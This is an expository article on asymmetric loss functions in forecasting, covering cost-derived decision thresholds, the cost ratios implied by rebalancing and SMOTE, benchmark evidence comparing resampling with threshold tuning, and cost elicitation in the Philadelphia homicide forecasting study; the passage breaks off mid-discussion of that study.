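# Asymmetric Loss Functions in Forecasting: Classifiers and Regressors That Penalize Errors by Direction

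## Why the direction of an error matters, and the threshold it implies

An asymmetric loss function penalizes a forecasting error according to its direction as well as its size. Most forecasting algorithms use a symmetric loss function, which penalizes a missed event as much as a false alarm, and a forecast ten units too high as much as one ten units too low. Their forecasts suit users who consider errors in both directions equally bad, but many users don't. For example, few patients would accept a missed cancer as readily as a needless biopsy, though a symmetric loss function counts each as one error.

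A forecast can be a class, a probability or a quantity. For a fruit grower worried about frost tonight, these could be "frost" or "no frost", a 12% chance of frost, or a low of −1°C. The class is closest to a decision, since the grower either lights the orchard heaters or leaves them off, but it is usually derived from a probability. Provost pointed out in a 2000 workshop paper, *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, that many classifiers (algorithms that sort cases into classes) first compute a continuous score and then compare it with a cutoff, typically 50%. Much of what follows is about where to set that cutoff.

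A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. Suppose the grower's penalty is 1 for a false positive (heating on a night without frost), 10 for a false negative (leaving the trees unheated on a frosty night), and 0 for a correct forecast. When the forecast is a quantity, the loss usually depends on the forecast error e, which the encyclopedia entry *Loss Functions* (2008) defines as the outcome minus the forecast. A positive e means the forecast was too low.

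*Risk* is the expected loss of a forecasting rule over the population it will be used on. Suppose that six of 100 spring nights are frosty, and that a missed frost costs a grower 10 and a false alarm costs 1. A grower who follows one rule lights the heaters on 19 nights, four of them frosty. The two missed frosts and 15 false alarms cost 2 × 10 + 15 × 1 = 35, or 0.35 a night. A grower who never lights the heaters pays 6 × 10 = 60, or 0.60 a night. If the 100 nights are typical, the heating rule has the lower risk, even though it makes 17 errors and never heating makes only six.

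The *base rate* is the share of cases in the population in which the event happens, here 6%. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated at 12% if frost arrives on about 12 of every 100 nights given that probability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) illustrates the practical value of calibration with a rain forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need three decimal places, but with calibrated probabilities they know how to move the cutoff when the losses from the errors change. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who announces 6% every night is perfectly calibrated for this orchard but doesn't help the grower choose which nights to heat.

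### The symmetry in the usual defaults

The error rate, the share of class forecasts that are wrong, is the risk when errors in either direction carry a penalty of 1. Squared error, the standard loss for quantities, is 9 for both e = 3 and e = −3. When forecasts and outcomes are restricted to 0 or 1, the mean squared error equals the error rate, because every wrong forecast has a squared error of 1. Neither measure distinguishes a frozen orchard from a wasted tank of fuel.

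Evaluations of classifiers often assume that both kinds of error are equally costly, though this is seldom anyone's considered view of the problem. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the evaluation metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, which is one minus the error rate, was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, with a share above 50% at both. The paper also restates the result that accuracy is a rescaled expected cost in which both errors cost the same, so researchers who report accuracy choose a cost ratio even if they don't mean to.

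Objections to this came from several fields, mostly with little reference to one another. In economics the standard citation is *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (Granger, 2001), a reprint of a paper that the econometrician Clive Granger first published in 1969. Granger argued that the costs of error in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and will often be non-symmetric. He proposed keeping the ordinary predictor and adding a constant bias, so that it errs more often in the less costly direction. He called this useful although suboptimal, and proved that under fairly general conditions the bias is zero when the cost function is symmetric. He also gave a simple expression for the bias when the cost rises linearly at different rates on the two sides (the pinball loss, covered in a later section).

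Economists have studied asymmetric loss more for quantities than for yes-or-no outcomes. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) described binary problems with general losses and many predictors as still not well understood. In machine learning, the standard reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Its central observation is that it is sometimes right to act on the less probable of two classes. For example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

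In criminal justice, the criminologist and statistician Richard Berk and his co-workers argued for weighting errors by direction. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (Berk, Bleich and colleagues, 2014) observes that logistic regression, the field's usual tool for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, implies a one-to-one cost ratio by default, which is usually not what the people using the forecasts want. Berk had also made the argument for forecasts of quantities. According to *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* (2017), he used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of an outcome instead of its average, in crime-prevention forecasts in 2011, because a forecast that is too low can leave a place with too little surveillance.

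### From a cost matrix to a threshold

With a yes-or-no event and a yes-or-no forecast there are four possible results. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, arrange their costs in a two-by-two matrix, using the abbreviation for each result as the symbol for its cost:

| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Event not forecast** | TN (true negative) | FN (false negative) |
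| **Event forecast** | FP (false positive) | TP (true positive) |

Let p be the probability of the event for a particular case, given everything known about it. Forecasting the event produces a false positive with probability 1 − p and a true positive with probability p, so the two options have these expected costs:

Forecast the event: (1 − p) × FP + p × TP

Do not forecast it: (1 − p) × TN + p × FN

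Forecasting the event is the better choice when the first line is no larger than the second. Collecting the terms in 1 − p on one side and the terms in p on the other gives

(1 − p) × (FP − TN) ≤ p × (FN − TP).

The brackets hold the *net costs* of the two errors, meaning what each error costs over and above the correct forecast in the same situation. Write a for the net cost of a false positive, FP − TN, and b for the net cost of a false negative, FN − TP. Then (1 − p) × a ≤ p × b, which rearranges to a ≤ p × (a + b), and finally to

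p ≥ a / (a + b).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. If correct forecasts have no cost, the threshold reduces to FP / (FP + FN). Dividing the numerator and denominator by FP gives 1/(1 + R), where the *cost ratio* R is the cost of one false negative divided by the cost of one false positive. If the two costs are equal, R = 1 and the threshold is 50%, the default in most software.

The derivation requires both net costs to be positive, meaning that a wrong label must cost more than the right one. Elkan calls these the reasonableness conditions. If a false positive costs no more than a true negative, while a miss still costs more than a true positive, the best policy is to forecast the event in every case, whatever its probability. When the conditions hold, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two net costs. Doubling every entry in the matrix therefore leaves it unchanged,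 as does adding the same amount to both entries in a column, because that amount is incurred whatever the forecast.

Suppose now that R = 10, so that missing the event is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Three people have risks of 5%, 12% and 60%:

| Risk | Expected cost if the event is not forecast | Expected cost if it is forecast | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
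| 5% | 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Do not forecast it |
| 12% | 0.12 × 10 = 1.20 | 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 | Forecast it |
| 60% | 0.60 × 10 = 6.00 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 | Forecast it |

A 50% cutoff would give the same forecasts as the 9.1% cutoff for the first and last of these people. The two cutoffs differ only for the person at 12%, who will probably not experience the event, although forecasting it still gives the lower expected loss. Moving the cutoff from 50% to 9.1% raises the expected number of errors among the three from 0.57 to 1.33, so a forecaster judged by accuracy would look worse, even though the expected loss falls from 2.10 to 1.78.

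The word "net" matters most when responding to a forecast costs money even if the forecast is right. The grower pays for fuel on every heated night, whether or not frost comes. Suppose fuel costs 1 and frost on unheated trees destroys fruit worth 11. The net cost of a false positive is 1, and the net cost of a false negative is 11 − 1 = 10, because the grower would have spent 1 on fuel if the forecast had been right. The threshold is again 1/11, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Flores and colleagues trace this cost model to a 1922 paper by Ångström and use it to show what accuracy implies in prostate cancer screening. If a miss leads to death and a false alarm leads to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, the net harms of the two errors are equal only when the dysfunction is half as bad as death. Because accuracy weights both errors equally, using it to evaluate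 screening implicitly assumes this valuation for every patient.

The derivation allows the threshold to vary from case to case, as Elkan's card-payment example shows. He supposes that refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying customers, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. For a $50 payment, a false positive has a net cost of $21 and a false negative a net cost of $70, so the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds 21/91, or about 23%. For a $1,000 payment, the net costs are $40 and $1,020 and the threshold falls to 3.8%, so the bank should refuse even a payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate.

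A false positive can also be the worse error. In their study of defendants released to await trial, Berk and colleagues treated wrongly predicting that someone would skip court (a false positive) as twice as bad as a false negative. That makes R one half and the threshold two thirds.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit the first derivation of the rule, as far as they know, to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and 1980. Elkan arrived at the same threshold in machine learning two decades later. Dominitz and Manski also find that practitioners have largely ignored the rule. In their assessment, a cutoff of one half is a convention that is well motivated only when the losses from the two errors are identical and the prediction model is correct. When medical panels do use a different cutoff, their reasons can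 be hard to find. American guidance on breast cancer recommends some form of preventive treatment once a woman's predicted five-year risk passes about 1.7%. By the formula, that threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is roughly 58 times as harmful as treating one who won't, and Dominitz and Manski could find no explanation of the threshold in the documentation. They also think it odd that the figure takes no account of age or other illnesses, which can change how much harm each error does.

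Dominitz and Manski calculated the *maximum regret* of several prediction methods, meaning the largest average shortfall from the best possible treatment across all the populations that the analyst cannot rule out. When unnecessary treatment and missed illness carried equal losses, a classifier built to minimize the error rate had a maximum regret of 0.13, against 0.50 for choosing a treatment with no data, and it beat the other simplified models they tried. When they made the loss from unnecessary treatment four times the loss from a missed illness, the same kind of classifier had a maximum regret of 0.30, worse than the 0.20 a doctor could achieve with no data. These are worst cases in a stylized problem with four types of patient and unlimited data, and an average clinic would fare better.

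The benefit of the threshold depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example of screening for osteoarthritis with R = 2 and hence a threshold of one third. Lowering the cutoff from one half to one third cuts the expected cost per patient by 17.4%, because the lower cutoff flags patients whose true risk is 40%. An overconfident model, whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, gives those same patients a risk of 22.9%, which is below both cutoffs, so the reduction disappears. Dominitz and Manski note that if the model is correct, one person can estimate the probabilities and another can apply the costs later, with nothing lost in the limit of large samples. But the formula's threshold may no longer be the best one when the model is wrong, and choosing the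 model and threshold together sometimes does better.

### Rare classes and unequal costs

The threshold depends only on the costs of the two kinds of error. A low base rate lowers the probabilities, so fewer cases reach the threshold, but it does not change the threshold itself. Much of the machine learning literature on "imbalanced data", where one class is far larger than the other, does not clearly separate how rare a class is from how serious each kind of error is.

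Class imbalance and unequal error costs often occur together, which helps explain why they are confused. Ling and Sheng's examples are cancer and a bomb carried onto a flight, both rare and terrible to miss. Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, goes further and says that imbalance matters in real applications mainly because misclassifying rare cases usually has a very high cost.

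Class imbalance and unequal error costs can occur separately. In a sorting office, one letter in 100 might belong to the neighboring district, with a mistake in either direction requiring one extra van trip. The class is rare, but the error costs are equal, so the right threshold is 50%. If no letter is ever more likely to belong to the other district, the office should keep them all, and its 1% error rate does not indicate a fault. In a basket of wild mushrooms, half edible and half deadly, the classes are balanced but the error costs are not. Throwing away a good mushroom wastes a little food, while eating a bad one may kill someone, so a cook should discard a mushroom even when the chance that it is poisonous is well below 50%.

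A classifier can be right never to forecast the rare class, as the sorting office example shows, despite the bad reputation of such classifiers. Provost wrote that if 99% of the data come from one class, accuracy is the goal, and the classifier will meet the same mix of cases in use, then labeling everything with the majority class is "the intelligent thing to do". Ling and Sheng likewise conclude that imbalance is a problem only when the errors differ in cost or when the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in the training data. Provost added that if the true costs and frequencies are known, a simple calculation gives the correct threshold. He complained that in many studies, researchers had demonstrated the "problem" of imbalance and then "solved" it by resampling, without asking whether setting the threshold properly would have been enough.

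Ling and Sheng report that analysts who do not know the costs of errors may set them in proportion to the class frequencies, a common shortcut that gives a class making up 1% of cases a cost ratio of 99 to 1. With R = 99, the formula gives a threshold of 1%, which is the base rate. The threshold equals the base rate in every such case, so the rule forecasts the event for everybody whose risk is above average. That may occasionally be a sensible policy, but the cost ratio comes from counting cases rather than from the consequences of errors, and for the misdirected letters it would be wrong by a factor of 99.

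Rarity causes one problem that has nothing to do with costs. A data set of 2,000 cases with a 1% base rate contains 20 examples of the event, which may be too few to learn what such cases look like. Changing the threshold will not fix this, and neither will copying the 20 examples until there are 1,000 of them, because, as Provost remarked, replication adds no information. Provost acknowledges the problem, as do Ling and Sheng, who classify it as insufficient data and treat it as separate from imbalance. Dominitz and Manski, who come to this literature from econometrics, are therefore a little too sweeping when they say they are perplexed that advocates of artificially balanced data do not explain why imbalance is a problem in the first place.

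## What rebalancing the training data does

Researchers with a rare class often leave the threshold at 50% and change the training data instead. *Rebalancing* means changing the class proportions in the training data, usually to 50:50. Suppose a training set has 10,000 cases and the event happened in 100 of them, a base rate of 1%. Call the other 9,900 the negative cases. An analyst can balance the classes in four common ways:

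| Procedure | What the analyst does | Training data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random undersampling | Deletes 9,800 negative cases at random | 100 events, 100 negative cases |
| Random oversampling | Copies randomly chosen events | 9,900 events, 9,900 negative cases |
| SMOTE | Adds 9,800 synthetic events | 9,900 events, 9,900 negative cases |
| Inverse-frequency class weights | Counts the loss on each event 99 times as heavily as the loss on each negative case | The original 10,000 cases, with equal total weight on each class |

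Undersampling discards 98% of the data in this example, and Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* that some discarded data may be valuable. Oversampling keeps all the data, but the identical copies it adds can lead a classifier to learn rules that are too specific. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011, an online copy of a 2002 paper) shows how this happens in a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions about their features. If the data contain many copies of one event, the tree draws a small box around that point and does not learn that nearby points are probably events too.

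Chawla and colleagues proposed SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, to widen those boxes. The algorithm takes a real event x_i, finds its five nearest neighbors among the other events, picks one of them, x_j, at random, and places a new event somewhere on the line between the two:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

In the paper's example, an event has the feature values (6, 4) and its neighbor has (4, 3). The difference is (−2, −1), so moving halfway to the neighbor (λ = 0.5) gives a new point at (5, 3.5). The algorithm labels this point an event, although nobody has observed a case there. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited the SMOTE paper by November 2026, half of them outside computer science.

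### The cost ratio in a balanced sample

There is a correct way to rebalance for unequal costs, and Elkan derived the general formula for it. Suppose a learner forecasts the event above a threshold p0, while the costs of the errors call for a threshold p*. His Theorem 1 says to multiply the number of negative cases by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p0)/p0].

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and multiplying the number of negative cases by m divides the odds of every case by m. A case with probability p* should end up with probability p0, so [p*/(1 − p*)]/m must equal p0/(1 − p0). Solving for m gives the formula.

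For the fruit grower with R = 10, the threshold p* is 1/11. If the software's cutoff is 50%, the first bracket equals 1/10 and the second equals 1, so the grower should keep one in ten frost-free nights. If 110 past nights had similar evening readings and ten of them turned frosty, the probability of frost on such a night is 1/11, equal to p*. After the deletion, ten frosty nights and about ten frost-free ones remain, so the software estimates 50%, exactly its cutoff.

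Most people who rebalance aim for 50:50 and accept whatever threshold follows, rather than starting from the costs. In the training set of 10,000, balancing multiplies the number of negative cases by 100/9,900, or 1/99. With p0 at 50%, Theorem 1 then gives p*/(1 − p*) = 1/99, so p* is 1%. Balancing the data and using a 50% threshold is therefore like using a 1% threshold on the original scale, which is right only if a missed event is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The analyst has adopted that cost ratio without choosing it. The shortcut of setting costs in proportion to class frequencies gives the same ratio.

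If the original data have the same base rate as the population, the implied cost ratio is the number of negative cases per event in those data. Chawla and colleagues used the first three data sets below. The fourth is a popular file of credit card transactions, which Musayev (2026) examined in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*.

| Event | Events | Negative cases | Cost ratio implied by balancing |
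|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 268 | 500 | 1.9 |
| Oil slick in a radar image | 41 | 896 | 22 |
| Calcification in a mammogram | 260 | 10,923 | 42 |
| Card fraud | 492 | 284,315 | 578 |

Few banks would accept the last figure. In Elkan's card-payment example, the cost ratio is 3.3 for a $50 payment and 25.5 for a $1,000 payment. It rises with the amount but never reaches 50, because refusing a legitimate customer also costs the bank its 2% commission on the payment.

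Critics call rebalancing ad hoc mainly because it makes the threshold depend on how common the event is, when it should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose two clinics screen for the same disease, which 1% of patients have at one clinic and 2% at the other. If both balance their data, the first treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the second as 49 times as bad, though the disease does the same harm to a patient at both. If the disease then became rarer, retraining on newly balanced data would raise both ratios. Aiming for a proportion other than 50:50 doesn't avoid the problem. Raising a 1% base rate to 20%, for example, implies that a missed case is about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Analysts who try several proportions and keep the one with the highest score are choosing this ratio by the score rather than by the harm each error does.

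This criticism does not apply when the implied cost ratio happens to be right. If the base rate is 9.1% and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a 50:50 sample gives the correct threshold. It also does not apply when the analyst uses Theorem 1 to calculate the sample proportions from the costs, because rebalancing then applies a cost ratio the analyst has chosen.

Balancing is also right for someone who wants to minimize the *balanced error*, the average of the error rates in the two classes. With 100 events and 9,900 negative cases, each false negative adds 1/200 to the balanced error and each false positive adds 1/19,800, so a false negative counts 99 times as much. A museum that wants its software to recognize a rare beetle as reliably as a common one might reasonably have this goal. The goal is harder to defend for a bank or a hospital, whose losses add up case by case.

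An analyst can also rebalance the data and then set a new cutoff to suit the costs. The objection about thresholds then does not apply, but the model's probabilities will no longer match observed frequencies unless the analyst corrects them.

Theorem 1 requires the mix of negative cases to stay the same even if their number changes, and some popular methods break this condition. Random deletion meets it on average, but deleting only the negative cases closest to the events does not. SMOTE instead changes the mix of events by adding synthetic ones between them. Intharah and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that these synthetic cases generally do not follow the distribution of the real ones, so 99 to 1 is an approximation when SMOTE is used.

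### Why some learners barely react

Rebalancing can move the threshold. It might also help a learner find better patterns, which is often what its advocates have in mind. Elkan examined this second effect for two families of learners that were standard in 2001 and concluded that it would be small.

A *Bayesian classifier* builds a separate description of each class. For frost, it estimates how often each temperature and humidity reading occurs on frosty nights and on frost-free nights. It then combines the two descriptions with the class frequencies to get a probability. Deleting frost-free nights at random changes the frequencies but not the descriptions, except that the frost-free one then rests on fewer examples. Elkan therefore saw little reason to expect better decisions at any particular base rate. The most common version, naive Bayes, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1,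 though it usually ranks cases in the right order. For naive Bayes, Elkan advised finding a good cutoff by testing, because changing the proportions to make 50% the cutoff is unlikely to help.

A decision tree grows by choosing, at each step, the feature that splits the cases into the purest groups. Let p be the share of events in a group. Elkan proved that if the algorithm measures impurity as √(p(1 − p)), the class proportions have no influence on which feature it chooses. To see why, multiply a group's impurity by its share of the data. The result equals

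√(share of all events in the group × share of all negative cases in the group) × √(base rate × (1 − base rate)).

The second square root is the same for every feature the algorithm could choose, so it cannot affect the choice, and the first does not involve the base rate. Other impurity measures, such as the entropy measure in the widely used C4.5 algorithm, do depend on the base rate, but Elkan argued that the effect is usually small because all the measures have similar shapes.

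The exception is pruning, in which most algorithms cut back branches of a grown tree that don't seem to improve its forecasts. When one class is rare, C4.5 often cuts the whole tree back to a single node that forecasts the common class for every case. Rebalancing would prevent this, but so would leaving the tree unpruned, which Elkan preferred. He recommended training on the data as given, smoothing the probability estimates, and then applying the threshold that follows from the error costs. Smoothing keeps small groups from producing extreme estimates. With the usual formula, a group with three events out of three gets an estimate of 80% instead of 100%.

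Elkan's argument relies on algebra and on other researchers' experiments with decision trees. It does not cover neural networks or the large tree ensembles that now dominate forecasting from tabular data, so the effect of rebalancing on those models has to be tested directly.

### Tests of forecasting performance

The earliest results seem to favor SMOTE. Chawla and colleagues used C4.5 trees to compare SMOTE combined with undersampling against undersampling alone. They reported the *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen event higher than a randomly chosen negative case. On each of eight data sets, the best amount of SMOTE gave a higher AUC, but only by 0.001 to 0.008. Provost had suggested that researchers try moving the threshold first, so Chawla's team also tried 17 thresholds at the ends of a tree's branches. SMOTE with undersampling did better throughout the range,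 but they ran this comparison on only one data set, of speech sounds.

Researchers have since proposed many variants of SMOTE, nearly always with favorable results. Intharah and colleagues audited 76 papers on imbalanced data and found 29 that report scores for both their own method and plain SMOTE. Excluding ties, the papers' own methods scored better in 79.0% of 1,395 comparisons. But these researchers were testing methods they had invented, and they compared them with SMOTE rather than with a better threshold. In 35 of the 71 papers that ran experiments, researchers chose their method's settings, or the amount of resampling, by looking at results on the evaluation data. Only three of the 71 tried moving the threshold as an alternative, one tried plain class weights, and two measured the cost of the errors.

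Intharah and colleagues also ran a benchmark of their own, with no method to defend, on 110 data sets and six types of learner. How good SMOTE looked depended on the measure:

| Measure | How often SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean (the geometric mean of the shares of events and negative cases classified correctly) | 83.5% |
| F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 61.8% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
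| PR-AUC (the area under the curve of precision against recall) | 34.3% |

*Precision* is the share of forecast events that happen, and *recall* is the share of actual events that the model forecasts. G-mean and F1 depend on where the cutoff is, while the other two measures depend only on how the model ranks the cases. The pattern is consistent with SMOTE mostly moving the cutoff. Balancing makes a classifier forecast the event more often, so it catches more events but raises more false alarms, a trade that tends to raise G-mean when the event is rare. Tuning the cutoff on the original data worked better than SMOTE. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many trees, it gave a median G-mean about 0.04 higher.

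In a smaller test, Intharah and colleagues applied SMOTE to TabPFN-3.5, which is pretrained on millions of synthetic tables and can classify the rows of a new table without further training. Across 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, separated the effect of the threshold more directly. They trained seven classifiers on 73 data sets, with and without five kinds of oversampling. When they left the threshold at 0.5, balancing raised the F1 of every classifier, and copying events at random worked about as well as SMOTE. When they tuned the threshold on separate validation data, balancing helped only a neural network and a support vector machine. The support vector machine was hardly a fair test, because their version output only labels and so had no threshold to tune.

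They also showed that choosing settings on the test data can make SMOTE look better than it is. When they chose each oversampler's settings this way, as many earlier studies had done, every version of SMOTE improved the AUC of every classifier. When they used validation data instead, the gains disappeared for the two strongest classifiers, XGBoost and CatBoost, both forms of gradient boosting. CatBoost without any balancing had the highest average AUC.

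### A study of 45 tasks

Musayev's study, from August 2026, appears at first more favorable to SMOTE. On the card fraud data, a random forest with the default threshold had an F1 of 0.861. Tuning the threshold lowered F1 by 0.002, and adding SMOTE as well reduced it to 0.838. He then repeated the procedure on 45 other tasks with between 1.5 and 178 negative cases per event. For each model, he chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data and measured the result on separate test data. Across these tasks, threshold tuning raised F1 by 0.059 on average and SMOTE raised it by 0.076.

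But Musayev also tuned the threshold for the models trained with SMOTE, and he compared them with untouched models at a threshold of 0.5. The gain of 0.076 therefore belongs to SMOTE and tuning together. Setting it against tuning alone, one type of model at a time, gives a different picture:

| Model | Gain in F1 from tuning alone | Gain from SMOTE plus tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | +0.135 |
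| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |

SMOTE's advantage comes entirely from the neural network. For the other three model types, the average gain was 0.067 from tuning alone and 0.044 from tuning with SMOTE.

The random forest, which gained nothing from tuning on the fraud data, gained more than any other model on the 45 tasks. Musayev's main conclusion is that results from a single data set do not generalize. His own study has some of the same weakness, because 30 of the 45 tasks are synthetic and the other 15 come from only three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine.

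The benefit of tuning also varied with how rare the event was. It was slightly negative with fewer than five negative cases per event, rose to 0.120 with 15 to 40, and fell to 0.045 with more than 100. Musayev suspects that when events are very rare, the validation data contain too few of them to find the best threshold reliably. He also found that a model's calibration error didn't predict how much tuning would help (the correlation was −0.09). This is not very surprising, because the threshold that maximizes F1 is generally below 50% even for a perfectly calibrated model. Musayev acknowledges that F1 rarely matches the economics of a real application, and that realistic costs might change which method looks best.

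### Resampling before splitting the data

Published results from applied work probably overstate the benefit of resampling. To test a model fairly, a researcher has to set the test data aside before resampling. Otherwise SMOTE can create a synthetic case on the line between a training case and a test case, which gives the model information about the test case during training. With plain oversampling, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test data.

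Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem and obtained the full text of 110 of them. Forty-six had resampled the whole data set before splitting it. Adjusting for how many papers appeared in each period, they estimate the share at 37%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. They also report that a 2021 re-examination of research on predicting preterm birth found more than 20 studies whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split before resampling.

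### Where resampling helps

Resampling does improve some models. The largest comparison of SMOTE and its relatives is a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, summarized by Intharah and colleagues, which covered 85 oversampling methods and 104 data sets. On average, SMOTE raised the AUC of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900 and that of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. Since the AUC does not depend on the classification threshold, changing the threshold could not have produced these gains. However, Kovács did not include a strong ensemble of trees. Elor and Averbuch-Elor did, and found that strong classifiers without balancing still outperformed weak ones with it.

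Small neural networks are the other consistent case, gaining from SMOTE after threshold tuning in both Musayev's study and Elor and Averbuch-Elor's. Musayev could not compare SMOTE with class weights for his network because the software did not accept weights, so weighting might have done as well (a later section covers weighting in neural networks).

For strong ensembles, the average effect of rebalancing is close to zero, but the effect varies between data sets. In one of their tests with gradient boosting, Intharah and colleagues found that, compared with leaving the data alone, SMOTE raised PR-AUC by more than 0.01 in ten of 30 groups of related data sets and lowered it by more than 0.01 in five. An analyst with enough validation data can train a model each way and compare the loss from each model's errors at its own best threshold.

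Rebalancing is also useful when a learner outputs only labels and accepts no weights. The analyst then has no threshold to move, so changing the training data is one of the few ways to make the forecasts reflect the costs. Theorem 1 gives the proportions to aim for. With a 1% base rate and a cost ratio of 10, the analyst should keep one negative case in ten, which leaves about ten negatives for every event.

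## Setting the cost ratio, and the Philadelphia homicide forecasts

Both the threshold formula and Theorem 1 start from a cost ratio, which somebody has to supply. This step can go wrong even when every cost is a sum of money. Elkan found an example in the German credit data, a public file of loan applicants that comes with its own cost matrix. The event is a default, and forecasting it means refusing the loan:

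| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve the loan** | 0 | 5 |
| **Refuse the loan** | 1 | 0 |

The two entries in the bottom row should be equal, because no money changes hands when the bank refuses a loan, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. They differ because the costs are measured from two baselines. Correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing a good customer costs 1, the forgone profit, measured from what the bank could have earned. Approving a bad one costs 5, the lost principal, measured from what the bank had before the decision.

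Elkan checks the matrix against two scenarios with four customers each. In the first, the bank approves one good customer and one bad one, and refuses one of each. It gains 1 from the good customer it approves, loses 5 on the bad one, and breaks even on the two it refuses, for a net change of −4. In the second, it approves four good customers and gains 4. The bank is 8 better off in the second scenario, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. Because the matrix counts repayment as zero, it leaves out the profit of 2 from the second scenario's two extra good customers.

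His remedy is to measure every entry from the same baseline, preferably the bank's position before it decides. Approving a good customer then costs −1, approving a bad one costs 5, and both refusals cost 0.

This correction does not change the threshold. In both matrices, the net cost of a false positive is 1 and the net cost of a false negative is 5, so the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is at least 1/6. The faulty matrix still gives the correct ranking of two lending rules applied to the same applicants, but it gives the wrong total cost. With that matrix, a branch that approves four good customers and a branch that refuses four bad ones both have a cost of zero, though only the first has earned anything.

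Mixed baselines can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an analyst counts the profit from a good customer twice, as a gain of 1 for approving the loan and a loss of 1 for refusing it. The net cost of a false positive becomes 2, the threshold rises from 17% to 2/7, or 29%, and the bank approves loans it should refuse.

### Sources of cost estimates

Correct forecasts often have costs too, especially in medicine. An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a cost of 95 to an undetected disease, 5 to an unneeded intervention and 15 to a disease that is detected and treated. The 15 covers the intervention and the harm the disease does despite it. Leaving a healthy person alone costs nothing. The net costs are therefore 5 for a false positive and 95 − 15 = 80 for a false negative, which gives a cost ratio of 16 and a threshold of 5.9%. Omitting the 15 would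 give a ratio of 19 and a threshold of 5%.

Some costs can be added up from public data. For pretrial detention, *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) lists lost income, childcare and the running costs of prisons, among other costs. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life-years, which combine length and quality of life in one number. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* notes that formal methods exist for eliciting these values, but that doctors' judgments tend to differ from patients' views, which ultimately matter more.

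In criminal justice, analysts have usually set the cost ratio by asking the officials who will use the forecasts. In the Philadelphia homicide study, they turned one such answer into a forecasting rule.

### Forecasting murder in Philadelphia

In 2005, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to develop a way to forecast murder. The following year, the department's clients made up more than 22% of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16% of its 406 murder victims. A typical officer supervised 150 to 200 people and saw each about once a month. The department wanted to find the small number who were most dangerous and concentrate its resources on them.

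Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, used data on more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004. They forecast charges of homicide or attempted homicide within two years. They included attempts because luck and medical care largely determine whether a shooting victim dies. Of the 30,000 cases they drew at random for training, 322 were positive, a base rate of 1.1%. A forecast that nobody would face such a charge would have been right about 99% of the time, but all its errors would have been false negatives.

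The team obtained the cost ratio in several conversations with administrators, who regarded a missed murderer as very costly. False positives did not trouble them much, because the main cost would be more intensive services. Those services might be a good idea anyway, since people flagged as likely murderers were also likely to commit other serious crimes. When the researchers pressed them for a number, the administrators broadly agreed that a false negative was about ten times as costly as a false positive.

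Berk and his co-workers then trained a *random forest*, which grows hundreds of decision trees on different random samples of the data and forecasts the class that most trees predict. They drew each tree's sample separately from the positive and negative cases, which is a form of rebalancing. For R = 10 and a majority vote, Theorem 1 suggests starting with about 2,970 negatives for every 322 positives in each sample.

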